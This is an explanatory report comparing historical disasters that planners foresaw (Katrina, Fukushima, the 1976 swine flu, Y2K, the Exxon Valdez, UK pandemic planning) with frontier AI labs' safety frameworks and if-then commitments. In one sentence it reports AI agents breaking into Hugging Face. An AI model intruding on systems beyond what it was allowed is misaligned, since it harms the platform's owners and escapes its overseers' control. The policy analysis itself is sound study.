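# Why correctly anticipated hazards go unmitigated, and frontier AI risk frameworks

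## The steps between a written warning and a working mitigation

Governments and companies often describe a disaster in studies, exercises and plans before it happens. Sometimes the disaster then unfolds much as the planners expected, and the measures they proposed are still not in place. Scholars of management and public administration have studied this gap for decades. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because the companies that train the most capable AI models publish *frameworks*, documents in which they list severe harms their models might one day make possible and promise matching safeguards. Readers of a framework need to know what still has to happen before it protects anyone.

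New Orleans is the best-documented example. In July 2004 more than 300 people from federal, state, parish and volunteer organizations spent a week working through an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, a slow-moving Category 3 hurricane flooded the city, killed 67,000 people and left 200,000 to 300,000 needing evacuation after landfall. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. Two days before landfall, staff at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, wrote in a briefing that Katrina's effects would exceed those in the exercise.

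*Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Katrina, describes what happened to the plan. Louisiana's emergency planners asked FEMA for money in August 2000, two years after a near miss, and got no answer at the time. When money came in 2004, FEMA officials thought the state's proposal too costly, and the state cut six topics from it, including evacuation before landfall. A follow-up session set for September 2004 did not take place because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. The session on transport finally met in late July 2005. Participants estimated that planning for buses and passengers was less than 10% done. They wrote a timeline that called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in position 50 hours before landfall, but no level of government arranged the buses.

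People disagree about how much the funding cuts mattered. *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (Government Executive, 2006) quotes Senator Susan Collins, who blamed them for the removal of a simulated evacuation from the exercise. FEMA witnesses told the Senate that other studies had already covered evacuation, and that scarce money was better spent on the neglected period after the storm.

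After a freeze in 2011 knocked out power plants in Texas, federal investigators recommended ways to protect them against cold. A worse freeze in 2021 was the fourth cold spell in a decade to endanger the grid. It left more than 4.5 million Texans without power, and at least 210 people died, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a joint inquiry by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets grid reliability standards (NERC). FERC's chairman, Rich Glick, said in a statement that nobody had acted on the 2011 recommendations.

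In this report, a *hazard* is something that could cause serious harm. A *warning* is a message to people who could act on the hazard that it exists or is approaching. A *plan* describes what they would do. A *mitigation* is a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe, and it is *working* only when it is in place, tested and switched on. A *commitment* is a promise to carry out a measure, often on a stated condition. New Orleans had a hazard, years of warnings and a 120-page draft plan, but it did not have the mitigation, which would have been buses with drivers.

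### Predictable surprises and the six steps

The management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins named such events *predictable surprises*. Bazerman's *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* defines one as an event that takes an organisation or nation by surprise even though the information needed to anticipate it was available. MDWiki's *Predictable surprise* lists their criteria: at least some people know of the problem, it is getting worse, it will probably end in a crisis, and decision-makers either give it no priority or respond too slowly to prevent severe damage. Prevention tends to cost a lot now and bring benefits much later. Bazerman sorts the causes into cognitive, organisational and political.

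West, in *Best In Brief*, summarises their remedy as recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. Leaders have to see the threat, rank it high enough, and get people to act. The sequence used here builds on those three parts but divides the later ones more finely, because "mobilisation" covers failures that have different causes and leave different evidence, such as a missing budget line, an overdue completion date, or a decision nobody made on the night. Once someone has recognised a hazard and written it down, six things have to go right.

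1. The plan names a measure that would work. The Pam participants had finished planning how to distribute supplies, but supplies do not move people out of a flooded city.
2. A threshold makes action due. A *threshold* is a stated level of danger at which a stated action has to begin. "Fifty hours before landfall" was one.
3. Someone pays for the measure.
4. Someone finishes it. FEMA received the draft transport plan two days before Katrina's landfall, about when the buses should already have been waiting.
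5. Someone acts on the warning as the hazard approaches. On the night of 28 August, staff at the federal coordination centre searched the Pam plan and found tasks for federal agencies that the response had not yet addressed.
6. The commitment survives when it becomes costly. FEMA's director reportedly pledged support for a New Orleans plan in 2001. The agency then moved staff to homeland-security work, and for a year the project went forward in starts and stops.

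Outside checks apply to all six steps, so they are not a seventh step. An auditor, a legislature or a regulator can ask whether the measure would work, whether the money has arrived, or whether anyone has tested the result.

A warning can also fail without a dramatic breakdown at any one step. Day and Dennis describe a 2015 report that Roger Dennis's team wrote for two New Zealand companies on how a pandemic could break the country's supply chains. It recommended cheap preparations, but they say neither government nor business made noticeable changes before 2020. Dennis is judging the reception of his own work, but he accepts some of the blame. He thinks the report was too dense and that his team should have gathered influential people and pressed them to test their supply chains.

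### What six fairly reliable steps add up to

Suppose that each step holds 90% of the time, and that success at one has no bearing on success at the others. The chance that all six hold is the product of the six chances:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

Even if each step looks dependable, the full sequence may often fail. If a mitigation requires six steps and each has a 90% chance of succeeding once the previous ones have, the mitigation will work only about 53% of the time. At 95% per step, it will work about 74% of the time. Reaching 90% overall would require about 98.3% per step.

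This reasoning is old in the study of public policy. *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984, third edition) followed a federal economic development programme in Oakland and treated the many approvals such a programme needs as probabilities to multiply. On that model, it is surprising that any federal programme succeeds, yet many do, and later writers tried to explain this paradox. *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (Bowen, 1982) added conditional probabilities and repeated attempts to the model and reached a markedly more optimistic result. Repeated attempts make a large difference. If a step that succeeds 90% of the time gets a second, independent try, it succeeds 99% of the time, and six such steps all succeed about 94% of the time. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, objected more fundamentally that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fitted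 only one special case. The 90% used here is also an illustration that nobody has measured.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this calculation, because steps often fail for a shared reason. Six independent steps that each work 90% of the time would all work 53% of the time. Without independence, that figure could be anywhere from 40%, if no two failures ever coincided, to 90%, if all the failures always happened together.

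In a more realistic case, there is a one-in-twenty chance of an event, such as a budget freeze, that breaks all six steps at once. Otherwise, each step holds independently in 18 cases out of 19. Every step still holds 90% of the time (0.95 × 18/19), but the full sequence now holds 0.95 × (18/19)⁶, or about 69% of the time. Shared causes therefore raise the chance of complete success, for given odds at each step, and make failures more likely to occur together. In New Orleans, a shortage of money at FEMA helped to stall the work, shrank the exercise and postponed the follow-up, so an inspector checking each step separately would have recorded three problems where one remedy might have been enough. Dependence between steps can also lower the chance of complete success. A stronger measure usually costs more, so choosing well can make the measure harder to pay for, which pushes the result below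 53%.

Protection is also usually partial, whereas multiplication treats it as all or nothing. During Katrina, search crews used a method from the Pam workshops, taking people first to the nearest high ground and then to a medical screening site. According to Government Executive, state and local officials argued that ideas from the exercise reduced the harm. The Senate investigators agreed that Pam had improved the response, but thought it would have helped far more if the work had been finished earlier.

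### What a frontier AI framework contains

A *frontier developer*, or *lab*, is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab's position differs from a flood planner's in that nobody knows exactly what a new model will be able to do until it exists. Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of gaining a dangerous ability, such as a rocket boost.

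Labs have responded with *if-then commitments*. A developer promises that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y will be in place, and that it will delay release or further development until they are. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is a primer on the idea by someone who helped develop it and was encouraging companies to adopt it.

In the primer's main example, the "if" is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it so that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the *weights*, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Theft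 matters because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model, or even keep it.

Someone then has to find out whether the "if" is true. The ideal experiment would ask novices to build the weapon, some with the model and some without it, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can replace the pathogen with a harmless one, or have a human expert play the part of a future model to learn where advice helps most. Most often they give the model an easier task, such as answering biology questions. A model that does badly on the easy task is unlikely to manage the hard one, though a bad score is misleading if the testers did not get the model's best work out of it. A good score is weaker evidence that the model can do the hard task, since it may have memorised similar problems. Because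 the tests are uncertain, a developer can leave a buffer by requiring the safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is near.

Part of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who think they will never arrive can sign the same commitment, since the second group expects to do little beyond the testing. The commitment covers the first two of the six steps, a measure and a threshold. The primer expresses hope that it will also help with money and completion, by giving a lab a date to staff and budget for. The commitment becomes expensive when the clause about delay applies.

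*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compares the published frameworks. The December 2025 update covered twelve.

| Part of the framework | What the developer sets out | Present in |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 of 12 |
| Timing of evaluations | When it tests for those abilities | 9 |
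| Full elicitation | How it avoids underestimating the model in tests | 7 |
| Deployment safeguards | Refusal training, monitoring and other barriers to misuse | 12 |
| Security of weights | Protection against theft | 11 |
| Conditions for halting release | When it will hold a model back | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building | 8 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
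| Updating | How it revises the framework | 12 |

These counts show only whether a framework includes a commitment, and the commitments themselves vary a good deal. For example, METR lists both Microsoft and OpenAI under halting release. Microsoft undertakes to pause when it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, while OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

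### From a first policy to a legal duty

The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team became METR, first suggested policies of this kind. Anthropic (2023) published the first from a major lab on 19 September 2023. It defined a catastrophe as harm directly caused by a model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into safety levels loosely based on the US government's rules for handling dangerous pathogens, specified safeguards for its current level and the next one, and left higher levels for later. It also committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could build models but could not yet meet the safety requirements for them.

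In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen organisations made a similar promise in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, to explain how they would stay within them, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model at all. They also agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. In December 2025, METR counted twelve organisations that had published frameworks, including only ten of the sixteen signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute as signatories with nothing published at the time of its listing, while IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had written only about AI that runs on devices. These six had not yet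 published a full plan for severe risks, although writing a plan normally takes less effort than carrying it out.

Legislators have since made some of this compulsory. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and a similar New York law signed in December 2025. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that calls for such frameworks, but developers who don't sign it must show by other means that they meet the binding rules behind it.

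The California law leaves developers to define their own thresholds, and they revise their policies over time. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026, adding *risk reports* (periodic accounts of the risks its models pose) and a public roadmap of safety goals. By July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4.

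## Checking that the hazard was really foreseen

A frontier AI framework mostly describes harms that have not happened, so its readers cannot yet compare it with events. They can learn from older disasters, but only from those that somebody really foresaw. After almost any catastrophe, investigators find an old memo that mentions something like it. If the memo was a clear warning, the failure lay in the steps that should have followed, but better funding and firmer deadlines would not have helped if it was one vague guess among hundreds.

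### Four tests for a usable warning

A warning counts as a correct anticipation here if it meets four conditions.

1. Someone wrote it down before the event.
2. It was specific about how the harm would come about, and where. "There will be another pandemic" is true, but it gives a planner little to work with. Even a detailed document can miss, as Britain's plan for pandemic influenza did when a coronavirus arrived in 2020.
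3. It reached someone with the power to act.
4. People already knew of a feasible mitigation.

The Hurricane Pam exercise meets all four tests. The scenario named the city and the kind of storm, federal and state officials took part, and buses are an old technology. Roger Dennis's report on New Zealand's supply chains does less well on the third test, as Dennis more or less concedes.

A lab's framework easily meets the first test, because it is public and dated, and also meets the third, because the company that wrote it controls the model. Frameworks vary on the second and fourth. A threshold about helping a novice build a biological weapon is specific, but Anthropic's first policy put off the safeguards for its higher levels. The tests also apply to incidents, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

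### Why old warnings look clearer than they were

The first test requires a written record because people misjudge the past once they know how it turned out, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reported three experiments with students in Israel.

In the first experiment, students read a short account of an unfamiliar episode, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the episode had ended, which was false for three of the groups. In one version of the Gurkha test, with 20 students in each group, the average estimates were as follows:

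| Outcome | Estimate by students told no outcome | Estimate by students told this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six such tests on four episodes, which gave 24 comparisons. The estimate rose in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

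A person may reasonably learn something from how a war ended, so a higher estimate is not in itself a mistake. In the second experiment, Fischhoff therefore told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed what other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. An official inquiry has much the same task as these students when it decides what people should have known.

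A written record helps but does not remove the problem. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts the students thought important. Those who had read that the British won gave a lot of weight to a line about British officers learning caution after sharp reverses, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won gave it little. Someone who reads an old risk register after a disaster will probably also give a lot of weight to the line that fits what happened.

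Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people in 2021 and found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. The other two attempts, in 2024 and 2025, failed. Other researchers have found the bias in many settings over fifty years, so it is probably real, but we can't assume that it adds ten points to every judgement.

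People misremember their own forecasts too. In 1972 Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, when people thought an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. A lab that wants to know in five years what it foresaw should therefore record and date its staff's probabilities now.

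### The warnings that nobody remembers

In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff traces this work partly to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter wrote that "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," and described how, before the Japanese attack, the signs of it were mixed with irrelevant and conflicting ones.

The same problem affects any collection of ignored warnings. People compile these collections by starting from disasters and searching backwards, so they miss the warnings that led to nothing. Suppose a government agency receives 100 warnings, each with a 5% chance of coming true. About five disasters follow, and after each one an inquiry finds an accurate warning in the files. To the public, it looks as if the agency ignored warnings that were always right, but about 95 of the 100 were wrong, and the agency had no way to tell which.

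Doing nothing may still have been a mistake. If each precaution costs $1 million and would avert a loss of $50 million, then taking all 100 precautions costs $100 million and averts about $250 million. If each would avert only $10 million, the same $100 million averts about $50 million. Telling which case applies requires an estimate of how often such warnings are right and of what acting on the wrong ones would cost. A count of the ignored warnings that came true is not enough.

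### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976, laboratory staff identified a new influenza virus, similar to the 1918 pandemic virus, in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. More than 200 recruits had caught it from one another, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Neustadt and Fineberg later interviewed the participants for *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study commissioned by the US health secretary. Most participants seem to have put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they kept these numbers to themselves.

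One adviser, Russell Alexander, wanted to know at what point the government would stockpile the vaccine instead of injecting it. A *New York Times* reporter who was in the room recalled that nobody answered. Staff at the CDC, the federal disease-control agency, had already rejected stockpiling because immunity took two weeks to develop after vaccination, and they thought air travellers could spread the virus across the country faster than that. The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo that combined manufacture, planning and vaccination into a single "go or no go" decision. The decision was due within two weeks because the manufacturers were about to lose their supply of eggs for growing vaccine.

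President Ford approved the vaccination programme. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached 45 million people in ten weeks, on a budget of $137 million, according to Sencer and Millar's *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). The pandemic never came, and on 16 December officials suspended the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyses and sometimes kills. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) counted 1,098 patients nationwide over four months, of whom 532 had recently had the vaccine. The researchers estimated the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or a little under 450 extra cases among 45 million people.

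The Fort Dix warning was a false alarm, but it meets all four tests. Officials wrote it down, it named a virus and the people at risk, it reached the president, and manufacturers knew how to make a vaccine. The tests therefore identify warnings that people could have acted on, and some of those will be false alarms.

Thirty years after the next health secretary dismissed him in February 1977, Sencer still thought it better to overreact when lives are at stake. The advisers' private odds allow a rough check of whether the programme was worthwhile. At a 20% chance of a pandemic, a $137 million programme pays for itself if it would avert at least $685 million of harm in a pandemic. At 2%, it would have to avert $6.85 billion. In a repeat of 1918, which by the CDC's figure killed 450,000 Americans, the programme would meet either threshold. For a mild pandemic, the answer depends on the odds,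 which is a good reason to state them openly. This calculation leaves out the harm from side effects.

Neustadt and Fineberg objected less to the bet than to how officials made it. Among the faults they list is "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided". Officials had to start manufacturing the vaccine right away, but they could perhaps have waited for a second outbreak before vaccinating people. The CDC did have a serious point about the speed of spread. A lab has a similar choice when early tests suggest a dangerous ability. It can build the safeguard at once and state in advance what further evidence would lead it to turn the safeguard on or shelve it.

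### The year 2000 problem

When a hazard does no damage, the warning may have been false or the mitigation may have worked. People still argue about which was true of the year 2000 problem. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so they could read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates. Governments and companies spent years finding and repairing these faults. The consultancy Gartner had forecast that this would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

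The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that much of this money was wasted. His best evidence is that countries and small businesses that prepared little did not suffer badly, as they should have if the danger had been as great as the warnings suggested. Italy and Russia, among other countries, started late and spent far less than the United States, Britain or Australia, and many small businesses did almost nothing.

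Engineers who worked on the repairs, such as the British software specialist Martyn Thomas, reply that they found and fixed real faults. Some faults they missed caused harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. In response to the comparison between countries, the engineers say that the laggards often relied less on computers and used software that American and European suppliers had already corrected.

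A fair test would compare repaired and unrepaired copies of the same system, but few people left an important system unrepaired to allow that comparison. Both sides may be right about different systems. Banks and benefit offices needed the repairs because they constantly calculate with dates. Quiggin's comparison is more persuasive against the costly checking of every device with a chip. AI developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by running a model in a closed test with a safeguard on and then off, and comparing the results.

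### Fukushima

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 is harder to classify. In July 2002 a government earthquake committee judged that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, off the country's northeast coast, with a probability of about 20% within 30 years. The plant's operator, TEPCO, later asked an affiliated company how such an earthquake would affect the site. Around April 2008 the company reported that the water could reach 15.7 metres above sea level. The main buildings, which also housed the emergency generators, stood on ground at 10 metres. These facts come from the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the case in which the court determined that the State ...* (2022). TEPCO looked into countermeasures, decided not to take any immediately, and instead asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study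 the 2002 assessment.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the site, with water up to 5.5 metres deep around the main buildings, or about 15.5 metres above sea level. The emergency power systems failed and the fuel in three reactors overheated. The water level nearly matched the estimate of 15.7 metres, but this was partly a coincidence. The estimate was for the southeast side of the site. On the east side, the estimated wave did not rise above the 10-metre ground, and the estimated flood near the main buildings was at most about 2.6 metres deep. The actual earthquake was far larger than the one in the assessment, and the sea also came in from the east.

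Japanese courts have disagreed about whether this made the state liable. In 2020 the Sendai High Court held the state liable to residents. It found that the responsible minister could have foreseen by the end of 2002 that a tsunami higher than the site might come, and should have ordered protection by the end of 2006. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in June 2022. It reasoned that an order would probably have led to a seawall designed for the estimated wave, mainly on the southeast side, and that the real tsunami would probably have flooded the site anyway.

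The majority's argument was about cause and effect, and the judges called the 2008 estimate reasonable. Many people still took the ruling to mean that nobody could have foreseen the disaster, and Claims Journal's *Japan Court Acquits Utility Executives in Fukushima Disaster* (2023) summarises it that way. CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, complains in *Supreme Court Ruling Rejects National Government Responsibility for Fukushima Evacuees* that the court avoided a clear answer on foreseeability. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported similar criticism from experts. One justice dissented. Another, Hiroyuki Kanno, agreed with the result but found it hard not to feel that TEPCO and the state had both been "excessively slow" to check the 2002 assessment.

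TEPCO's former executives faced two other sets of proceedings. In a civil suit, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them in July 2022 to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen in damages, the largest award on record in Japan. The judges considered the 2002 assessment scientifically reliable, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Tokyo High Court reversed the award in June 2025, holding that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. The criminal case concerned the deaths of 44 people, most of them sick and elderly patients evacuated from a hospital. World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives* covers the first acquittal. An appeal court upheld it in January 2023, and Newsday reported that the Supreme Court did the same in its final ruling of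 March 2025, again on the ground that the size of the tsunami was unforeseeable.

Lower courts have since followed the 2022 judgment on the state's liability. In September 2026, the Osaka District Court thought that regulation could hardly have prevented the accident, but ordered TEPCO to compensate some of the evacuees (张, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, 2026, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua). In October, the Sendai High Court also cleared the state, and the plaintiffs plan to appeal, according to *故郷きれいにして返せ* (2026) in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, しんぶん赤旗.

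The courts disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. A criminal court needs stronger proof than a civil one, and a claim against the state also requires proof that regulation would have helped. But the two Tokyo courts in the damages suit considered the same executives and the same 2008 estimate, and reached opposite conclusions about foreseeability.

Fukushima clearly meets the first and third tests, since a written estimate reached the company that ran the plant. It partly meets the second, because the estimate had the right mechanism and site but the wrong size and direction. The fourth depends on what counts as a known mitigation. If only a seawall counts, the Supreme Court's doubts are reasonable. Watertight rooms for the generators might have protected them from a wave from any direction, but Kanno wrote that no experts seem to have seriously proposed such measures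 before the accident. The 2008 estimate was good enough to require a decision, which TEPCO put off, but it is much less certain that a prompt decision would have prevented the accident.

### Does measured preparedness predict outcomes?

Single cases can mislead, so researchers have also compared many countries. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the *Global Health Security Index*, with research by the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second. Within months, both were reporting some of the highest Covid-19 death tolls.

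Early studies found no benefit from a high score on the index. Abbey and colleagues (2020) ranked 36 mostly rich countries by their handling of the pandemic and found that the ranking did not match the index. Haider and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between the score and either detection speed or mortality. Studies like these can show that the index poorly predicted the figures countries reported in the first months, but not that preparedness was useless, because population age and record-keeping distort those figures.

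The distortion can be large. Suppose an infection kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else infected. In a country where 20% of people are over 65, it kills 1.08% of those infected (0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 0.1%). In a country where 3% are over 65, it kills about 0.25%. If the younger country also records only one death in three, its reported death rate will be about 13 times lower, even if both governments did equally well. Rich countries tend to have older populations, better records and higher scores on the index, so comparing reported deaths makes preparedness look useless or even harmful.

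Later researchers tried to correct for this and reached different conclusions. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators used estimates of true infections and deaths in 177 countries and adjusted for age. It still found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or deaths per infection. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another.

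Ledesma and colleagues (2023) got a different answer in *BMJ Global Health*. They used *excess deaths*, the number of deaths above what would be expected in a normal year, which include Covid-19 deaths not recorded as such. To account for age, they divided each country's figure by the number expected if each age group had died at the same rate as in a reference country. After they also adjusted for income, countries with higher index scores had lower mortality. This result appeared with one set of excess-death estimates but not with two others, from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*. Several of the researchers also worked for the organisations that produce the index.

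Adjusted studies like these are better evidence than the early rankings, but they still compare fewer than 200 countries that differ in many other ways. They can show whether high scores and low mortality go together, but not what would happen if a particular country raised its score.

The index also measures capacity, and a country scores the same for a plan whether or not its leaders use it. METR's count of which elements appear in AI developers' frameworks has the same limitation, and there are no outcome data yet to test the count against.

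## Writing a plan that would change the outcome

An organisation can publish a disaster plan without having the people or equipment to carry it out. In *Mission Improbable*, a 1999 book about preparations for nuclear accidents, huge oil spills and nuclear attack, the sociologist Lee Clarke calls such plans *fantasy documents*. He argues that they have no chance of working but serve the organisation and the public as symbols of control. Their writers need not be lying. Guillén's (2001) review of the book describes organisations as overconfident, and much of their planning as an effort to reassure various groups that they could handle an emergency.

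### An oil-spill plan in Alaska

Clarke coined the phrase while studying the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound in March 1989 and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. In a piece for his publisher, the University of Chicago Press, he recalls finding out in the public library at Valdez, where the Trans-Alaska pipeline ends, that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

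Alyeska, the company that ran the pipeline, had a spill plan that state and federal agencies had approved. The plan made Alyeska responsible for the immediate response. After the grounding, a state official told Alyeska's president to ready aircraft with dispersants, chemicals that break up an oil slick, but some of the aircraft and chemicals were as far away as Arizona. Within a day, the state's environment commissioner could tell that Alyeska was not carrying out the plan. Clarke judged the accepted clean-up strategies for the Sound unworkable.

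In Alyeska's defence, the agencies knew some of the plan's limits when they approved it. The plan's figures implied that a spill of only about 4,000 barrels would leave oil on the shore, even in good conditions and with every clean-up method in use. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 65 times as much.

The knowledge needed for a better response was available before the spill, but nobody had made Alyeska buy the equipment. Afterwards, the state ordered the company to be able to start containing a spill within two hours. Alyeska had 38 days to comply or risk the closure of its terminal. Industry experts quickly designed a much stronger response system, modelled on one at the Sullom Voe oil terminal in Shetland, and Alaska later wrote many of its elements into law.

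Clarke applies the label to most corporate contingency plans, according to Grist (2010), which interviewed him after BP's oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. Paul 't Hart, a professor of public administration, applies it to the plans in place before the Fukushima accident. He summarises the planners' reasoning roughly as follows: a serious accident will not happen in Japan, and if one does, we will contain it on site, so we need no plan for failing to contain it.

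Clarke's work shows that fantasy documents exist and can pass official review, but it doesn't show how common they are. He chose hazards so extreme that planners had little experience to draw on, and people tend to examine a plan closely only after it has failed.

Even an unrealistic plan may be worth writing, because people who plan together learn who owns the boats and who can authorise spending, and they get used to working together. The Hurricane Pam exercise helped search crews in this way during Katrina, but it did little for the evacuation by bus, which participants had barely started to plan. This benefit goes to the people who do the planning. If a consultant writes the plan, or the staff who wrote it have since left, the organisation is left with only the document. The US government spent millions of dollars on a regional disaster plan for the New York area, and a senior emergency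 manager in the city later said that nobody had ever opened it.

### Britain's plan for an influenza pandemic

Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry, examines a much more careful plan, the influenza pandemic strategy that the Department of Health published in November 2011. It was still the only UK-wide pandemic strategy when Covid-19 arrived. Hallett praises its aims, which were to limit illness, protect society and the economy, and keep the public's trust.

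The planners assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5% of those people would die if no treatment worked. For the UK's 2020 population of about 67 million, the number of deaths could reach:

67,000,000 × 0.50 × 0.025 = 837,500

They also expected between 1% and 4% of people with symptoms to need hospital care, which would be 335,000 to 1.34 million patients.

The stated aim for the first 15 weeks was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths, perhaps half of them within three weeks. At that peak, 5,000 to 7,500 people would have died each day. Hallett concludes that when officials called the UK well prepared, they meant that it could manage deaths on this scale rather than prevent them.

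The planners reasoned that it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new influenza virus where it emerged or when it reached Britain, and that local measures were unlikely to buy much time. That may be true of a fast-spreading influenza, and Hallett accepts that the success of efforts to slow or stop an epidemic depends on the disease and the available medicines. But the planners treated the question as settled, so they never worked out what to do if a virus could be held back.

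Hallett lists this neglect of prevention as the first of four flaws. The strategy contained nothing on *suppression*, which means cutting infections enough to make an epidemic shrink. The government expected to rely on advice and voluntary compliance. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that the strategy should have been a plan for preventing a pandemic's disastrous effects rather than dealing with them. Hallett includes him among those responsible for leaving it unchanged.

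The second flaw was that the plan covered only influenza. Officials thought a country that was ready for flu would be ready for anything. The health service routinely used testing, contact tracing and isolation in a separate programme for rare and very dangerous infections. Nobody connected that programme to the plan, so nobody had prepared to use these measures across a whole country, as Covid-19 required.

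Third, the planners promised a response in proportion to the threat but described mild, moderate and severe pandemics too vaguely for anyone to act on. They noted that hospitals could provide only emergency services in a severe pandemic. Hospital managers could learn what to expect from this, but not what to do or who should do it.

The fourth flaw was the lack of an economic plan. Catherine Little, a senior Treasury official, told the Inquiry that her department did not have the resources to write detailed plans for every contingency. George Osborne, chancellor until 2016, added that a plan is pointless if the country can't pay for it. Hallett agrees that a rigid plan would have been little use, but thinks the Treasury could have prepared a range of options for different kinds of pandemic.

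Hallett also found that officials assessed risks without considering what the country could actually do about them, which made the assessment an "academic exercise". She recommends that officials use the risk to decide which capabilities to build, then recalculate the risk using the capabilities they have. For example, if mass testing and tracing cut the share of people who fall ill from 50% to 20%, deaths would fall from 837,500 to 335,000 on the strategy's other assumptions. A minister who sees only the larger number can't tell that the testing system would prevent about half a million deaths.

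Some of this criticism benefits from hindsight. Hallett writes that the flaws were there for everyone to see, but international bodies had rated Britain's preparations highly, and Osborne said nobody had thought a lockdown possible until China imposed one. The narrow focus on influenza is harder to excuse. Two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had caused deadly outbreaks since 2002, and officials never revised the strategy to include what other countries had learned from them or the lessons of later rehearsals such as Exercise Cygnus in 2016.

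When Covid-19 came, ministers effectively abandoned the strategy. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the Inquiry that they devised lockdown as they went along, with no guidelines on when to impose it or what it should achieve.

### What the labs' frameworks commit them to

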